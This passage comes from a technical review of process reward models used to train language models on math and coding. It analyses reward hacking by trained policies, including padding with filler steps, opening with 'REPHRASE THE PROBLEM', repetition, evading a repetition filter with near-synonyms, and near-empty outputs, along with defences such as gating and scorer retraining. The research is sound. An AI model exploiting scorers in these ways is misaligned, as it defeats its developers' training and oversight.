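The progress term looks like a shaping reward with γ = 1, but each step is credited only with its own progress, not with later progress. If later progress were included, the terms would cancel as above and, on average, teach the policy nothing new. Leaving it out lets the policy learn from progress but loses shaping's guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same. Setlur and colleagues used α = 5 for their smaller policy. At that weight, a step that raises the prover's chance of success by 0.1 and lowers the policy's own by 0.4 still has a net gain of 0.1 (5 × 0.1 − 0.4).

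A separate prover is necessary because the answer reward already reinforces, on average, the steps that raise the policy's own chance of success. Using the policy as its own prover would only repeat that signal. A prover much stronger than the policy may succeed from almost any partial solution, and a much weaker one may fail from all of them. In both cases, progress is close to 0 for every step.

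Setlur and colleagues turn this into a lower bound on how much one small, idealized update improves the policy. Up to a constant, the bound is the average over partial solutions of

$$\operatorname{Var}_{a\sim\pi}\!\left[A^{\mu}(s,a)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\!\left[A^{\mu}(s,a)\,A^{\pi}(s,a)\right].$$

The variance is large when the prover's progress differs widely among the steps the policy might write. The other term is positive when the prover and the policy tend to benefit from the same steps, and negative when they don't. (The last lines of the printed proof subtract this term, contradicting the earlier lines and the explanation in the text.) The bound has no term for the prover's strength, so a weak prover can help a stronger policy.

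One way to get a suitable prover is to let the policy try K times and count a success if any attempt is right:

$$Q^{\text{best-of-}K} = 1 - (1 - Q^{\pi})^K.$$

On a hard problem, suppose one step gives the policy a 5% chance of success and another gives it 10%. With four attempts, the chances of at least one success rise to 19% and 34%, so the gap is about three times as wide. On an easier problem, chances of 50% and 60% rise to 94% and 97%, and the gap shrinks from 10 points to less than 4. The best number of attempts, K, therefore depends on how hard the problems are. When Setlur and colleagues used progress to guide a search, four attempts worked better than two or thirty-two.

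They also tested the theory on a toy task in which a small network had to write a hidden sequence of five tokens. The progress rewards came from almost exact success rates, so scorer errors did not affect the results. With a suitable prover, the policy reached 100% accuracy in 350 iterations, about ten times faster than with the answer reward alone. Provers that were too weak or too strong gave no benefit.

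For mathematics, they trained a scorer to predict the prover's success and used it to train Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. On the MATH problems, both policies finished more than 7 percentage points ahead of policies trained on the answer reward alone (the abstract gives the gain as more than 6). The 2-billion-parameter policy needed about a sixth as many training samples to match the answer-reward run. The original 2-billion-parameter model was the best prover for both policies, although both soon solved problems better than it did.

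The gain in sample efficiency doesn't count the completions needed to train the scorer. Each training set had more than 300,000 partial solutions with about 20 rollouts each, or about 6 million completions. The reinforcement learning run for the smaller policy, with 10,000 iterations and a batch size of 32, used only about 320,000 solutions. Building a scorer for a single run therefore doesn't save compute, though a developer who can reuse the scorer may still save some.

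Setlur and colleagues also tried rewarding the prover's chance of success without subtracting the earlier value. In several runs, the policy learned to begin every solution with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". With a capable prover, that line gets a high success score even though it makes no progress. The main text describes these policies as producing only rephrasings, but the responses printed in the paper go on to attempt the problem, and at least one gets the right answer.

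### Linking the steps to the answer by probability

Zhang, Shan and colleagues, who are not the group behind the Qwen PRMs, build the change in success into the scorer itself. Their conditional reward model (CRM), which Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, trained on Math-Shepherd data, estimates h_t. This is the chance that step t makes the right answer unreachable, given that it was still reachable before. The chance that a solution stays on track through all T steps is then

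$$S_T = (1-h_1)(1-h_2)\cdots(1-h_T).$$

With log S_t as the potential and γ = 1, the step reward is the change in potential:

$$r_t = \log S_t - \log S_{t-1} = \log(1 - h_t).$$

For example, if the four steps of a solution have h values of 0.05, 0.10, 0.60 and 0.10, the rewards are −0.05, −0.11, −0.92 and −0.11. Before rounding, they add up to −1.18, the natural logarithm of the solution's estimated 31% chance of being right.

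Training raises S_T for correct solutions and lowers it for wrong ones. For wrong solutions, it also raises the estimated probability that the first error occurred at the labelled step. The step scores therefore have to match whether the answer is correct as well as the step labels, which an ordinary PRM's training doesn't require.

The paper cites the 1999 theorem as a guarantee, but CRM doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. Its final potential is log S_T instead of 0, so the total reward is the scorer's rating of the finished solution. The runs without answer checking also have no true reward to preserve, so if the final potential had been 0, every solution to a problem would have had the same total reward and the model would have had nothing to learn. Bahrpeyma makes the general point that when a learned reward replaces the task's own reward, invariance isn't defined without an explicit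 link between the two.

Adding a reward for a checked answer doesn't restore the guarantee. If a right answer adds 1, a wrong solution with S_T = 0.9 totals −0.11, which is higher than the −0.20 for a right solution with S_T = 0.3.

The results are nevertheless good. The table shows the average reported accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B after training, with one average for three larger benchmarks (MATH500, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench) and another for three small exams with 100 problems in total (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023).

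| Reward | Larger benchmarks | Small exams |
|---|---|---|
| Checked answers only | 50.9% | 36.4% |
| Ordinary PRM only | 46.8% | 26.9% |
| PRM with min-form return only | 47.8% | 36.6% |
| CRM only | 52.4% | 44.7% |
| PRM with min-form return, and checked answers | 54.6% | 38.9% |
| CRM and checked answers | 55.2% | 44.1% |

On the larger benchmarks, training with CRM alone scores about 1.5 points higher than training with checked answers. Its lead is much wider on the small exams, but these results are noisy. On the 2024 AIME, for instance, the policy trained with CRM alone solved 13 of the 30 problems, and adding checked answers reduced that to 10. The comparison with the ordinary PRM is more convincing because both scorers learned from the same data. The policy trained with the ordinary PRM drifted into long, repetitive text as its reward rose, while the one trained with CRM stayed stable.

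Two further tests show that this stability depends on both the scorer and the formula. When Zhang and colleagues kept the CRM scorer but used 1 − h_t as the reward, solutions became very short and accuracy on MATH500 was 71.4%, compared with 77.8% for the logarithm. Taking the logarithm of an ordinary PRM's scores led to the same kind of collapse. The short solutions in the 1 − h_t run are surprising because positive step rewards should favour long ones. CRM's own rewards are never positive, so their sum favours short solutions, and an empty opening sentence with a low h would score almost perfectly. The formula allows this exploit, although the policy didn't learn it in the reported runs.

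### Making the step rewards sum to zero

Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models*, keep the checked answer as the true reward and convert the PRM's scores so that they can't change which solutions are best. Their simpler method subtracts the solution's mean step score from each score:

$$F'_t = F_t - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}F_k.$$

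The scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.6 have a mean of 0.65, so subtracting the mean gives new rewards of 0.25, 0.15, −0.35 and −0.05. With γ = 1, the new rewards for any solution add up to 0. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change them, so it no longer matters where the scale puts zero.

Their other method, an adaptation of action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping (ADOPS), changes the step rewards only when they would let a wrong solution's total match or exceed a right one's, or give right solutions different totals. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 and the best right solution collects 3 from its steps, for a total of 4. If a padded wrong solution collects 5, ADOPS reduces its total to just under 4. A right solution that collects only 2 from its steps gets an extra 1, which raises its total to 4. A wrong solution that collects 2.5 is already below 4, so its rewards don't change.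 The method needs a checked answer for every solution and some way of knowing what the best right solution would collect.

Forbes and colleagues tested the methods on about 84,000 stored solutions to 5,750 questions from the VersaPRM dataset, with each step labelled +1 or −1. They added each solution's step rewards and answer reward to get its return, then checked which solutions had the highest return for their question. A false negative is a correct solution without the highest return, and a false positive is an incorrect solution with it.

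| Step reward | Right, highest return | Right, lower return (false negative) | Wrong, highest return (false positive) | Wrong, lower return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw labels | 7.4% | 44.8% | 3.2% | 44.6% |
| Delta | 51.6% | 0.6% | 13.5% | 34.2% |
| Mean subtracted | 52.2% | 0% | 0% | 47.8% |
| ADOPS | 52.2% | 0% | 0% | 47.8% |

The 44.8% overstates how bad the raw labels are. If three right solutions have returns of 6, 7 and 9, two of them count as false negatives even though a right solution has the highest return. A better measure is the share of highest-return solutions that were wrong, which was 3.2 of every 10.6, or about 30%. Training a policy to maximize that return would often push it toward a wrong answer.

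Delta produces false positives because, after the cancellation, its total is the first step's label plus the answer reward. A wrong solution with a good first step (1 + 0) therefore scores higher than a right one with a bad first step (−1 + 1). Some of the 13.5% may also come from questions that no stored solution answered correctly, where a wrong solution with a good first step can have the highest return by default.

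The zeros in the last two rows were guaranteed. After mean subtraction, a solution's total equals its answer reward, so correct solutions always rank above wrong ones. Removing the PRM's rewards would give the same result. The analysis shows that raw step labels can favour wrong solutions. It involved no training, so it can't show whether the corrected rewards help a policy learn or stop it from exploiting the PRM.

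There is a particular reason to want a training run. In an earlier version of the method, which Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, describe, a step reward could be cancelled only at the same step or a later one. Mean subtraction drops that condition, and the first step's reward now depends on scores for steps that the policy hasn't written yet. But the usual return credits a step only with rewards from that step onward. If m is the mean score of the whole solution and m_{<t} is the mean of the steps before t, that return is

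$$G_t = (t-1)\,(m - m_{<t}).$$

From the second step on, the policy can raise this return by raising the solution's mean score. Adding ten filler steps scored 0.95 to the example increases the mean from 0.65 to 0.86. The fourth step's return rises from −0.05 to +0.59, and every filler step has a positive return, although the whole solution's total is still 0. Crediting every step with the whole solution's total could avoid this, but then the PRM would contribute nothing. The proof covers the choice between finished solutions, but a standard step-by-step update may still reward padding.

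### Where the guarantee stops

Even when all its conditions hold, the theorem covers only the best possible policy, which a finite training run may never get near. Forbes and colleagues saw this in their 2025 experiments with Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which an agent must explore for a long time before it scores. A bonus for visiting unfamiliar places helps agents learn the game, but it can also distract them from scoring. Three earlier methods for making such bonuses harmless preserved the best policy in theory, but only ADOPS, a newer method, did better than the unmodified bonus.

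*Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) adds a reward for varied solutions to a language model's training, in a form meant to preserve the best policy. The paper warns that the model may still optimize for variety during training, because on hard problems variety is much easier to achieve than a right answer. The method therefore caps the bonus and gives it only for correct solutions.

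The "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM" runs are another example. Setlur and colleagues point out that rewarding the prover's success and rewarding its progress lead to identical updates if training can consider every possible next step. Real training samples only a few steps, and in that setting rewarding success led to a useless habit, while rewarding progress worked.

An inaccurate baseline can also make the update differ from what the theory predicts. In the earlier table, a critic that had learned the shaped returns perfectly would cancel the shaping rewards completely. If the critic instead predicts 0 everywhere and λ = 0, each step is credited only with its own reward, and the advantages from shaping are +0.4, −0.1, −0.5 and −0.3. The update then favours any step that raises the PRM's score, because the calculation omits the return that would have cancelled this effect. Real critics fall between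 these extremes, so the PRM's influence, and the policy's opportunity to exploit it, depend on how inaccurate the critic is.

Potential-based shaping allows a discount factor γ below 1 as long as the shaping formula and the return use the same value, but mean subtraction assumes γ = 1. For example, the rewards 0.25, 0.15, −0.35 and −0.05 sum to zero without discounting. With γ = 0.9, their total is about +0.07, and the same rewards in ascending order total about −0.09, so the policy gains by putting its highest-scoring steps first. Cancelling each reward at the end of the solution would fix this, but the amount subtracted has to grow to offset the discount. At γ = 0.9, cancelling a reward from the first of forty steps takes a penalty about 61 times as large. *SHAPE* (2026), which also rewards gains in potential, varies the discount factor with length, so the standard cancellation doesn't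 automatically apply.

*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) uses a learned score for reasoning quality as its potential and presents a proof that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. But it sets the potential to 0 at the start instead of at the final state, where the condition requires it, so the shaping rewards add up to the score of the finished response. By Grześ's argument, adding this score can change which response is best.

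In this case, a developer may want the change. If the true reward checks only the final answer, a policy that reaches right answers through unsound steps is already optimal, and shaping that meets every condition will keep it optimal. To train the policy to use sound reasoning even when unsound reasoning would reach the same answer, the step scores have to change the total reward, but then the policy can also increase its reward by exploiting errors in those scores.

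## Tying step rewards to checked answers

Checking solutions against reference answers limits the damage from a PRM's errors, because the check is much harder to fool than the PRM. Developers have added answer rewards for some problems, counted process scores only for solutions that pass the check, and retrained the PRM on answer labels while the policy learns.

### Answers for a tenth of the problems

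Cheng and colleagues trained models with PURE, their min-form method, on about 8,000 problems. In one set of runs, they used the reference answers for a random tenth of these problems. A correct answer to one of those 800 problems earned 1 point on top of the PRM's rewards. The PRM was the only source of reward for the other 7,200. The table gives the average accuracy they report on five benchmarks.

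| Policy | Checked answers only | PRM only | PRM, with answers for a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 48.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |

Nearly all of the gain in the top row comes from AMC23, where accuracy rose from 60.0% to 82.5%, or nine more problems out of 40. The average on the other four benchmarks rose by only 0.6 points. The 49.3% is also the reported average that doesn't match its component scores. The other two policies gained 2 and 3 points, spread more evenly across the benchmarks.

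Every PRM-only run eventually broke down, while the mixed run on Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed about as stable as the run with checked answers only. The mixed run used twice the learning rate of the PRM-only run, which should have made a breakdown more likely. Some of its accuracy gain may also come from the higher learning rate rather than the checked answers.

Gadetsky and colleagues tested the same mix in 2026 with both of their PRMs, the one trained on human labels and the unsupervised uPRM. They used PURE's code, three random seeds and identical settings across runs. The table shows averages over three benchmarks. If a policy broke down before training ended, the table uses its last usable checkpoint.

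| Policy | Human-label PRM | Human-label PRM, with answers for a tenth | uPRM | uPRM, with answers for a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | No usable checkpoint | No usable checkpoint | 54.3% | 54.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No usable checkpoint | 47.2% | 48.6% | 48.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 45.8% | 46.5% | 47.3% | 47.2% |

With uPRM, adding checked answers to the reward made no difference to accuracy. With the human-label PRM, all three policies broke down even with answers added, and in one pair of runs on the 1.5-billion-parameter policy, the breakdown came earlier with answers than without. Gadetsky and colleagues conclude that adding answers does not necessarily improve the result or delay hacking. Their table does show one small sign of a delay, in that Qwen2.5-7B never reached the first checkpoint at iteration 50 with the human-label PRM alone, but did in two of the three runs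 with answers added.

The two papers' accuracy results are closer than their headline numbers. On the three benchmarks both used (MATH-500, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench), the mix changed the accuracy of Cheng and colleagues' Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 54.9% to 54.6%. Their other two policies gained a little over 2 points on these benchmarks, but each gain came from a single run scored at its best checkpoint.

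The disagreement about hacking is real, and a simple calculation suggests where it could come from. Suppose a share f of the problems has answers. If an exploit raises the PRM's return by Δ on every problem and lowers the chance of a right answer by p, it raises the average reward whenever

$$\Delta > f\,p.$$

Gadetsky and colleagues' human-label PRM gave nearly empty responses a return of about 0.65. If honest solutions average 0.5, a blank response gains 0.15 on every problem. If the policy solves 70% of the problems and a tenth of them have checked answers, a blank response loses an average of 0.7 on that tenth, or 0.07 across all problems. The exploit still raises the average reward, and would do so until about 21% of the problems had checked answers. If honest solutions average 0.6 instead, the gain is 0.05, and checking a tenth of the problems is enough to make the exploit lose reward.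 A modest difference in how two PRMs score blank text could therefore decide whether the same mix of problems with and without checked answers works. The two groups built their PRMs on different language models, and neither reports the comparison that would settle this.

The policy may also break down too quickly for the answers to help. At 64 problems per iteration, a policy that breaks down at iteration 30 has seen fewer than 200 problems with answers. The run that broke down earlier with answers than without may have done so by chance. Gadetsky and colleagues suggest trying a larger share of answers or a different weight, and both suggestions also follow from the inequality.

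### Right answers with the wrong habits

Even checking every answer does not help against an exploit that leaves the final answer right, because p is then zero. Cheng and colleagues call the resulting solutions pseudo-positive samples and blame them for the sudden collapse of their run with doubled step rewards.

Repetition in wrong solutions had done no harm because those solutions earned no answer reward. Once repetitive solutions began to pass the answer check, the update reinforced the repetition. Presumably the policy had stated the answer and then kept writing. But once the repetition spread, accuracy fell too.

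Cheng and colleagues tried a repetition filter that measures how much text any two parts of a solution share, starting from their first words. It catches copied sentences, but the policy evaded it by using near-synonyms. Cheng and colleagues argue that process reward models should also learn to score patterns such as endless repetition.

### Paying only for solutions that pass

A stricter arrangement gives no credit for reasoning unless the result is right. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReCode*, use it to train models that write programs, where running a set of tests replaces the comparison with a reference answer. They call the algorithm Consistency-Gated GRPO (an earlier version of the paper used the name Posterior-GRPO). Its reward is

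$$R = R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{out}} + \mathbb{1}[R_{\text{out}} = 1]\; R_{\text{proc}}.$$

R_format is 1 if the response has the required layout, and R_out is 1 if the program passes every test. R_proc is a learned score from 0 to 1 for the reasoning that precedes the program, and the indicator sets it to zero if any test fails. Because the score covers the reasoning as a whole, this tests gating a learned process reward without step-level credit.

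To create training data for the scorer, a 32-billion-parameter model wrote a line of reasoning for each problem, then an improved version and a damaged one, which might contain a false statement or a gap in the logic. The scorer learned to rate the better of two versions higher. On 219 pairs of real model reasoning that people had checked, it picked the better one 62.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4-Turbo scored 63.7%, so the task is hard, but a policy trained on this score alone would still be learning from a very unreliable signal.

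The rough scorer still helped when its score was gated. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct averaged 50.4% on a set of coding benchmarks before training, 54.9% after GRPO with test results only, and 58.5% with the gated score. The model trained with the gated score also wrote 23.4% fewer tokens on LiveCodeBench than the one trained on test results only. The same scorer, trained only on coding problems, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average on math benchmarks from 48.0% to 51.5%. That gain came from 4 points on Minerva Math and two more problems solved on a 30-problem exam, with no change on MATH-500.

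Fan and colleagues also removed the gate and added the three rewards together. The reasoning score climbed to nearly 1.0 within 50 steps, while the policy's coding stopped improving. A softer gate, which multiplied the reasoning score by the share of tests passed, did better than plain addition but worse than the strict gate. These comparisons cover the first 500 training steps.

Addition can fail because the policy raises its average reward over many attempts, and in that average a gain in one signal can offset a loss in the other. This can happen even though a passing program always earns at least as much as a failing one with the same layout. Let p be the pass rate and q the average reasoning score. If we leave out the format reward and treat q as the same for passing and failing programs, the average reward is p + q under addition and p(1 + q) with the gate.

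| Policy | Pass rate | Reasoning score | Average reward, added | Average reward, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50% | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Mild exploit | 30% | 1.0 | 1.30 | 0.60 |
| Severe exploit | 10% | 1.0 | 1.10 | 0.20 |

The gate removes the incentive for the severe exploit but not for the mild one. A passing program earns a gated reward between 1 and 2, so a change can raise the average reward while lowering the pass rate by up to half. Multiplying the reasoning score by 0.1 would limit that drop to about a tenth of the pass rate. Fan and colleagues saw steady improvement, so this evidently didn't happen in their training.

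The gate discards the reasoning scores of all programs that fail, even when some of the reasoning is good. Fan and colleagues describe sound plans that failed because of a missing import. More importantly, if all the attempts at a problem fail, the gated rewards are equal and the problem gives GRPO no training signal, just as with test results alone. If all the attempts pass, GRPO can still use the gated rewards to favour the better reasoning, whereas test results alone would give no signal. The extra information therefore goes to problems the policy can already solve. VeriGate, described earlier, does the opposite and uses the PRM only when every attempt has failed. This provides a signal on the hardest problems, but there is no right answer among the attempts to limit the PRM's influence.

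### Keeping the solutions on which both signals agree

A PRM can be used to filter the training data. PROF, a method from 2025, keeps only samples whose step scores match whether the answer is correct, meaning correct solutions with high step scores and wrong solutions with low ones. If the update then uses only the answer reward, the policy can't earn extra reward by adding steps.

Both kinds of discarded solution can be misleading to learn from. A wrong solution with high step scores may contain only one slip, and a right solution with low step scores may contain a Miracle Step. But the right solution may also be sound, and the PRM may have misjudged it. When the 7-billion-parameter Qwen PRM flags a step in a right-answer solution, the flag is usually wrong on easy problems and usually right on hard ones. If a filter discarded every right-answer solution with a flagged step, most of the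 solutions it removed would be sound on easy problems and flawed on hard ones.

Filtering doesn't entirely remove the incentive to write for a high PRM score either. If two correct solutions differ only in style and the filter keeps only the one whose style the PRM scores higher, only that one gets reinforced. The pressure should be weaker than with a direct reward, since a solution gains nothing from scoring higher than it needs to pass the filter.

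### PRIME: retraining the scorer as the policy changes

The methods so far leave the PRM as it was when training began. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, retrain it on every batch. This would be very expensive with a PRM that needs step labels, so they use the implicit PRM of Yuan and colleagues, which learns from answer labels and scores each token by how much more probable the scorer makes it than a reference model does. Their method, PRIME, starts with three copies of one language model, which serve as the policy, the scorer and the reference. At first the scorer and the reference agree on everything, so every token scores zero. Each iteration then runs as follows:

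1. The policy writes four solutions to each of 256 problems.
2. A program checks the answers. For code, the label is the share of tests passed.
3. A filter keeps the problems of medium difficulty for the current policy.
4. The scorer and the reference read the remaining solutions, and the log-ratio of their probabilities gives each token its process reward.
5. The scorer trains on the same solutions, with the checked answers as labels.
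6. The algorithm computes advantages from the process rewards and the answer rewards, and the policy takes a PPO-style update.

For token t of solution i, with K solutions per problem, the advantage is

$$A_{i,t} = \sum_{s \ge t} \gamma^{s-t}\,(r_{i,s} - b_i) \;+\; R_i - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \ne i} R_j.$$

The first part subtracts b_i, the average process reward in the other solutions, from each process reward r, then takes the discounted sum. The second part is the usual leave-one-out advantage for the answer reward R. Computing the two parts separately avoids the numerical problems that mixing the raw values can cause.

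Step 5 is the defence against reward hacking. If an empty opening sentence scores well, the policy will produce more responses that start with one. The answer check labels them all as wrong, and the scorer learns to make them less probable than the reference does, which turns their scores negative. The policy can still exploit an error for a few iterations, but not for hundreds. Like mixing, this defence doesn't catch repetitive solutions with right answers, because they are labelled 1 and the scorer learns to favour them.

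By default, the policy update uses the scores from step 4, which the scorer computed before its own update. Cui and colleagues also tried rescoring the batch after that update. The scorer became more accurate, but the policy's training rewards stayed about the same.

### Frozen and updated scorers compared

To test whether the retraining matters, Cui and colleagues trained a separate implicit PRM in advance on 500,000 extra solutions. They ran PRIME once with this PRM frozen and once with it updated on every batch, and measured how often each version rated a correct solution above an incorrect one among the policy's latest attempts. The frozen PRM started out accurate but became steadily less so, while the updated PRM improved. The policy trained with the updated PRM also performed better.

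The scorer in the best run had no advance training. It started as a copy of the policy's starting model, and it beat the scorer trained in advance on 500,000 extra solutions, whether that scorer was frozen or updated. Cui and colleagues suggest that a scorer trained only on the policy's own solutions has less of a mismatch to overcome.

This is good evidence that a fixed scorer becomes less accurate during training, but weaker evidence about step scores. The test compares ratings of whole solutions, and a scorer can rank solutions correctly while crediting the wrong tokens. All the runs also included an answer reward for every problem, so they don't show how long updating the scorer would delay a collapse like that seen in PRM-only training.

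PRIME reached the same training reward as answer checking alone in 40% of the training steps, and its final training reward was 6.9% higher. Cui and colleagues describe the first result as a 2.5-fold gain in efficiency, but that figure counts only steps. Each PRIME step takes more compute because a second model has to score the solutions and then train on them, and the reference model has to read them too.

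The table compares test accuracy after 240 steps, averaged over five mathematics and two coding benchmarks. REINFORCE here means the plain update with no baseline.

| Algorithm | Answer reward only | With PRIME |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 38.1% | 41.0% |
| PPO | 35.8% | 39.4% |
| GRPO | 36.1% | 37.8% |
| REINFORCE | 36.0% | 37.8% |

The PRIME paper reports an average of 36.9% for RLOO with only the answer reward, but the seven scores it lists average 38.1%. PRIME's advantage in the main comparison is therefore 2.9 points, not 4.1. PRIME scored higher with all four algorithms, so chance is an unlikely explanation, though the sizes of the gains come from single runs. When training continued to step 592, PRIME with RLOO reached 43.9%.

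### Where PRIME's gain comes from

One of Cui and colleagues' experiments suggests that PRIME's gain may have little to do with credit for individual steps. They tried the scorer in two roles, on top of plain REINFORCE. In one, its running total q over the tokens so far served as a baseline for the answer reward. In the other, its token scores were rewards, as in PRIME. With γ = 1, the two advantages are

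$$A_t = R - q_{t-1} \qquad\text{and}\qquad A_t = R + \sum_{s \ge t} r_s = R + r(y) - q_{t-1}.$$

The second equation holds because the scores from token t onward add up to r(y), the score of the whole solution, minus q_{t−1}, the score of the text before token t. The two versions therefore differ only by r(y), which is the same for every token. Because q_{t−1} depends only on text written before token t, subtracting it doesn't change the average update, so on average this form of PRIME trains the policy on the checked answer plus a learned rating of the complete solution.

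Using the scores as rewards achieved 37.8% on the test problems, compared with 36.6% for the baseline version and 36.0% for plain REINFORCE. So most of the improvement over REINFORCE came from adding the whole-solution rating, although the token scores may have reduced noise. The rating can help because it distinguishes between solutions that the answer check treats as equal, such as two correct solutions when one looks more like the policy's other successes.

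The RLOO version subtracts the average process reward once per token, which favors shorter solutions when that average is positive and longer ones when it is negative. This is much like the per-step baseline that led Cheng and colleagues' policy to write single-step solutions. Suppose a 100-token solution and a 400-token solution both have process rewards that total 0.6, and the baseline is 0.003 per token. With γ = 1, this part of the advantage is +0.3 for the first token of the shorter solution and −0.6 for the first token of the longer one.

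Cooper also trains the policy and its reward model together, so it too needs reliable labels for new solutions. If the reward model were retrained on its own judgements of the policy's latest solutions, nothing would correct the judgements that were wrong.

### Combining a frozen scorer's scores differently

Li, Wang and colleagues argue in *Step-GRPO* (AAAI 2026) that a static PRM can't adapt as the policy's behaviour changes, so the policy overfits to the PRM's local signals and neglects the solution as a whole. They consider updating the PRM necessary in principle but too resource-intensive, and they leave their own PRM frozen. Instead, they use a new method to combine its step scores into one reward per solution.

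The formula weights each step by an attention mechanism that gives more influence to early and highly scored steps, then divides the result by a term that grows with the number of steps. If all n steps have the same score s, the weights no longer matter and the reward is

$$r = \frac{s}{\ln(n + e)}.$$

Ten steps scored 0.9 each earn 0.35, while a single step scored 0.9 earns 0.69. This discourages padding but also encourages very short solutions, so the answer reward has to offset that second effect. Li and colleagues combine the format, answer and PRM rewards in the ratio 1:4:3. If those are the weights, a one-step guess in the right format earns 3 × (0.69 − 0.35), or about 1 point, more than a ten-step attempt before the answer reward is counted. The ten-step attempt then earns more on average only if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than about 25 percentage points.

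Training that cost an estimated $38 raised a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model with 1.5 billion parameters from 28.7% to 36.7% (11 of 30 problems) on the 2024 AIME, and its solutions became much shorter. In a comparison on another model, attention weighting did better than taking the minimum, mean or maximum of the step scores. The PRM was the small Skywork model whose score had climbed above 0.8 in Tiwari and colleagues' run while the policy solved almost nothing. Li and colleagues' policy started out much stronger and had an answer reward, and either difference could explain why it improved.

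None of this tests the claim about static scorers, because no run updated the PRM. The paper also groups PRIME with methods that overfit to static PRMs, but PRIME retrains its scorer on every batch. The paper's review of earlier work even credits PRIME with avoiding reward hacking. PRIME's comparison of a frozen scorer with an updated one remains the more direct evidence for the claim.

### Problems without answers

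Gating, PRIME, and any filter that compares step scores with answers need a checkable result for every training problem. Where such a result exists, answer checking alone already works fairly well, and step scores add speed or a few points of accuracy. Step scores would help most on tasks whose results can't be checked, such as writing a proof in ordinary prose or a research plan, but these safeguards can't be used there. The hardest checkable problems also get little help, because gating gives no reward when every attempt fails, and PRIME's filter is meant to remove problems that are too hard for the policy.

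*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) states the restriction more narrowly, describing PRIME as applicable only to tasks with binary outcomes. However, PRIME's own coding runs use the share of tests passed as the label, so graded outcomes are possible. The method in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* trains the implicit PRM on pairs of attempts, which requires knowing which attempt was better but not an absolute score for either.

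A model's own confidence is a poor substitute for checked answers, at least in code. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) compares GRPO on checked results with training that rewards a model for being certain of its output. Accuracy on LiveCodeBench had risen to 15.4% by step 100 with checked results, but had fallen to 9.3% by step 200 with one of the certainty rewards, and models trained this way learned to produce truncated outputs. Gadetsky and colleagues' uPRM also gets its signal from a language model's probabilities, yet two of three policies trained on it without trouble, so using such a signal does not by itself make training fail.

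Mixing is the only one of these methods that can train on problems without answers, and PURE did so for nine problems in ten. But Cheng and colleagues chose the remaining tenth at random from a single set of competition problems, so the policy could not distinguish problems with answer checks from those without. A developer who mixes checkable calculations with uncheckable proofs loses that protection, because the policy can learn to write careful solutions to the calculations and exploit the PRM on the proofs.

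## Whether learned step rewards beat answer checking and other sources of step credit

When a program can check the final answer, a PRM is worth using only if it improves on that check enough to justify the labels and compute it needs and the risk that the model being trained will exploit it. It should also beat other ways of crediting individual steps, several of which need no specially trained scorer.

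### DeepSeek-R1 and other disclosures

The best-known rejection of PRMs comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a reasoning model trained mainly by reinforcement learning, and it lists PRMs among the attempts that failed early in the project. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's history, gives the reasons. Steps are hard to define in general reasoning, and it is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. A learned process reward also "inevitably leads to reward hacking", so the developers would have to keep retraining it. DeepSeek also gave up on a tree search that relied on learned scores for unfinished solutions, because the value model that produced those scores was hard to train.

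"Inevitably" is stronger than the later evidence supports, since two of the three policies that Gadetsky and colleagues trained on uPRM finished without any sign of hacking. But those runs were too small to show whether a scorer would stay reliable through training as long as R1-Zero's. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the first version of the model, on 512 GPUs for about 198 hours, or roughly 100,000 GPU-hours, which gives a policy far more chances to find an exploit.

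R1-Zero's rewards came from simple rules that checked the answer and the format. DeepSeek did use learned reward models for R1 itself, but according to the survey by Wang and colleagues, only in the last stage of training, for helpfulness and safety. Even there, *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the policy exploited the helpfulness model and got worse at complex reasoning. (That model scores whole responses, so this isn't evidence about PRMs in particular.)

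Other laboratories have published work on PRMs without showing that they train their main models on them. OpenAI's 2023 results were about selecting among answers, and Alibaba's Qwen team released its PRMs with tests of error-finding and selection. Google has said that it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. Taken strictly, that would rule out scoring the reasoning steps, because any score below the baseline acts as a penalty. This evidence doesn't establish what the laboratories do with their newest models.

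### What final answers can teach in principle

One would expect forty step labels to teach much more than a single label for the answer. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that, under certain conditions, the difference is limited. They consider a fixed set of n solutions of H steps each, where the learner sees only the total reward R of each solution. The learner fits a step reward function whose sum over each solution comes as close as possible to R:

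$$\hat r = \arg\min_{r} \sum_{\text{solutions}} \Big( \sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h, a_h) - R \Big)^2.$$

It can then pass these estimated step rewards to any algorithm designed for real ones. Let J(π) be the average true reward of a policy π, and Ĵ(π) its average under the estimated rewards. With probability at least 1 − δ, and up to a constant factor,

$$|\hat J(\pi) - J(\pi)| \lesssim H^{3/2} \sqrt{\frac{C(\pi)\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}},$$

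where |𝓡| is the number of candidate reward functions, which must include the true one. C(π) measures how well the data cover the policy's behaviour:

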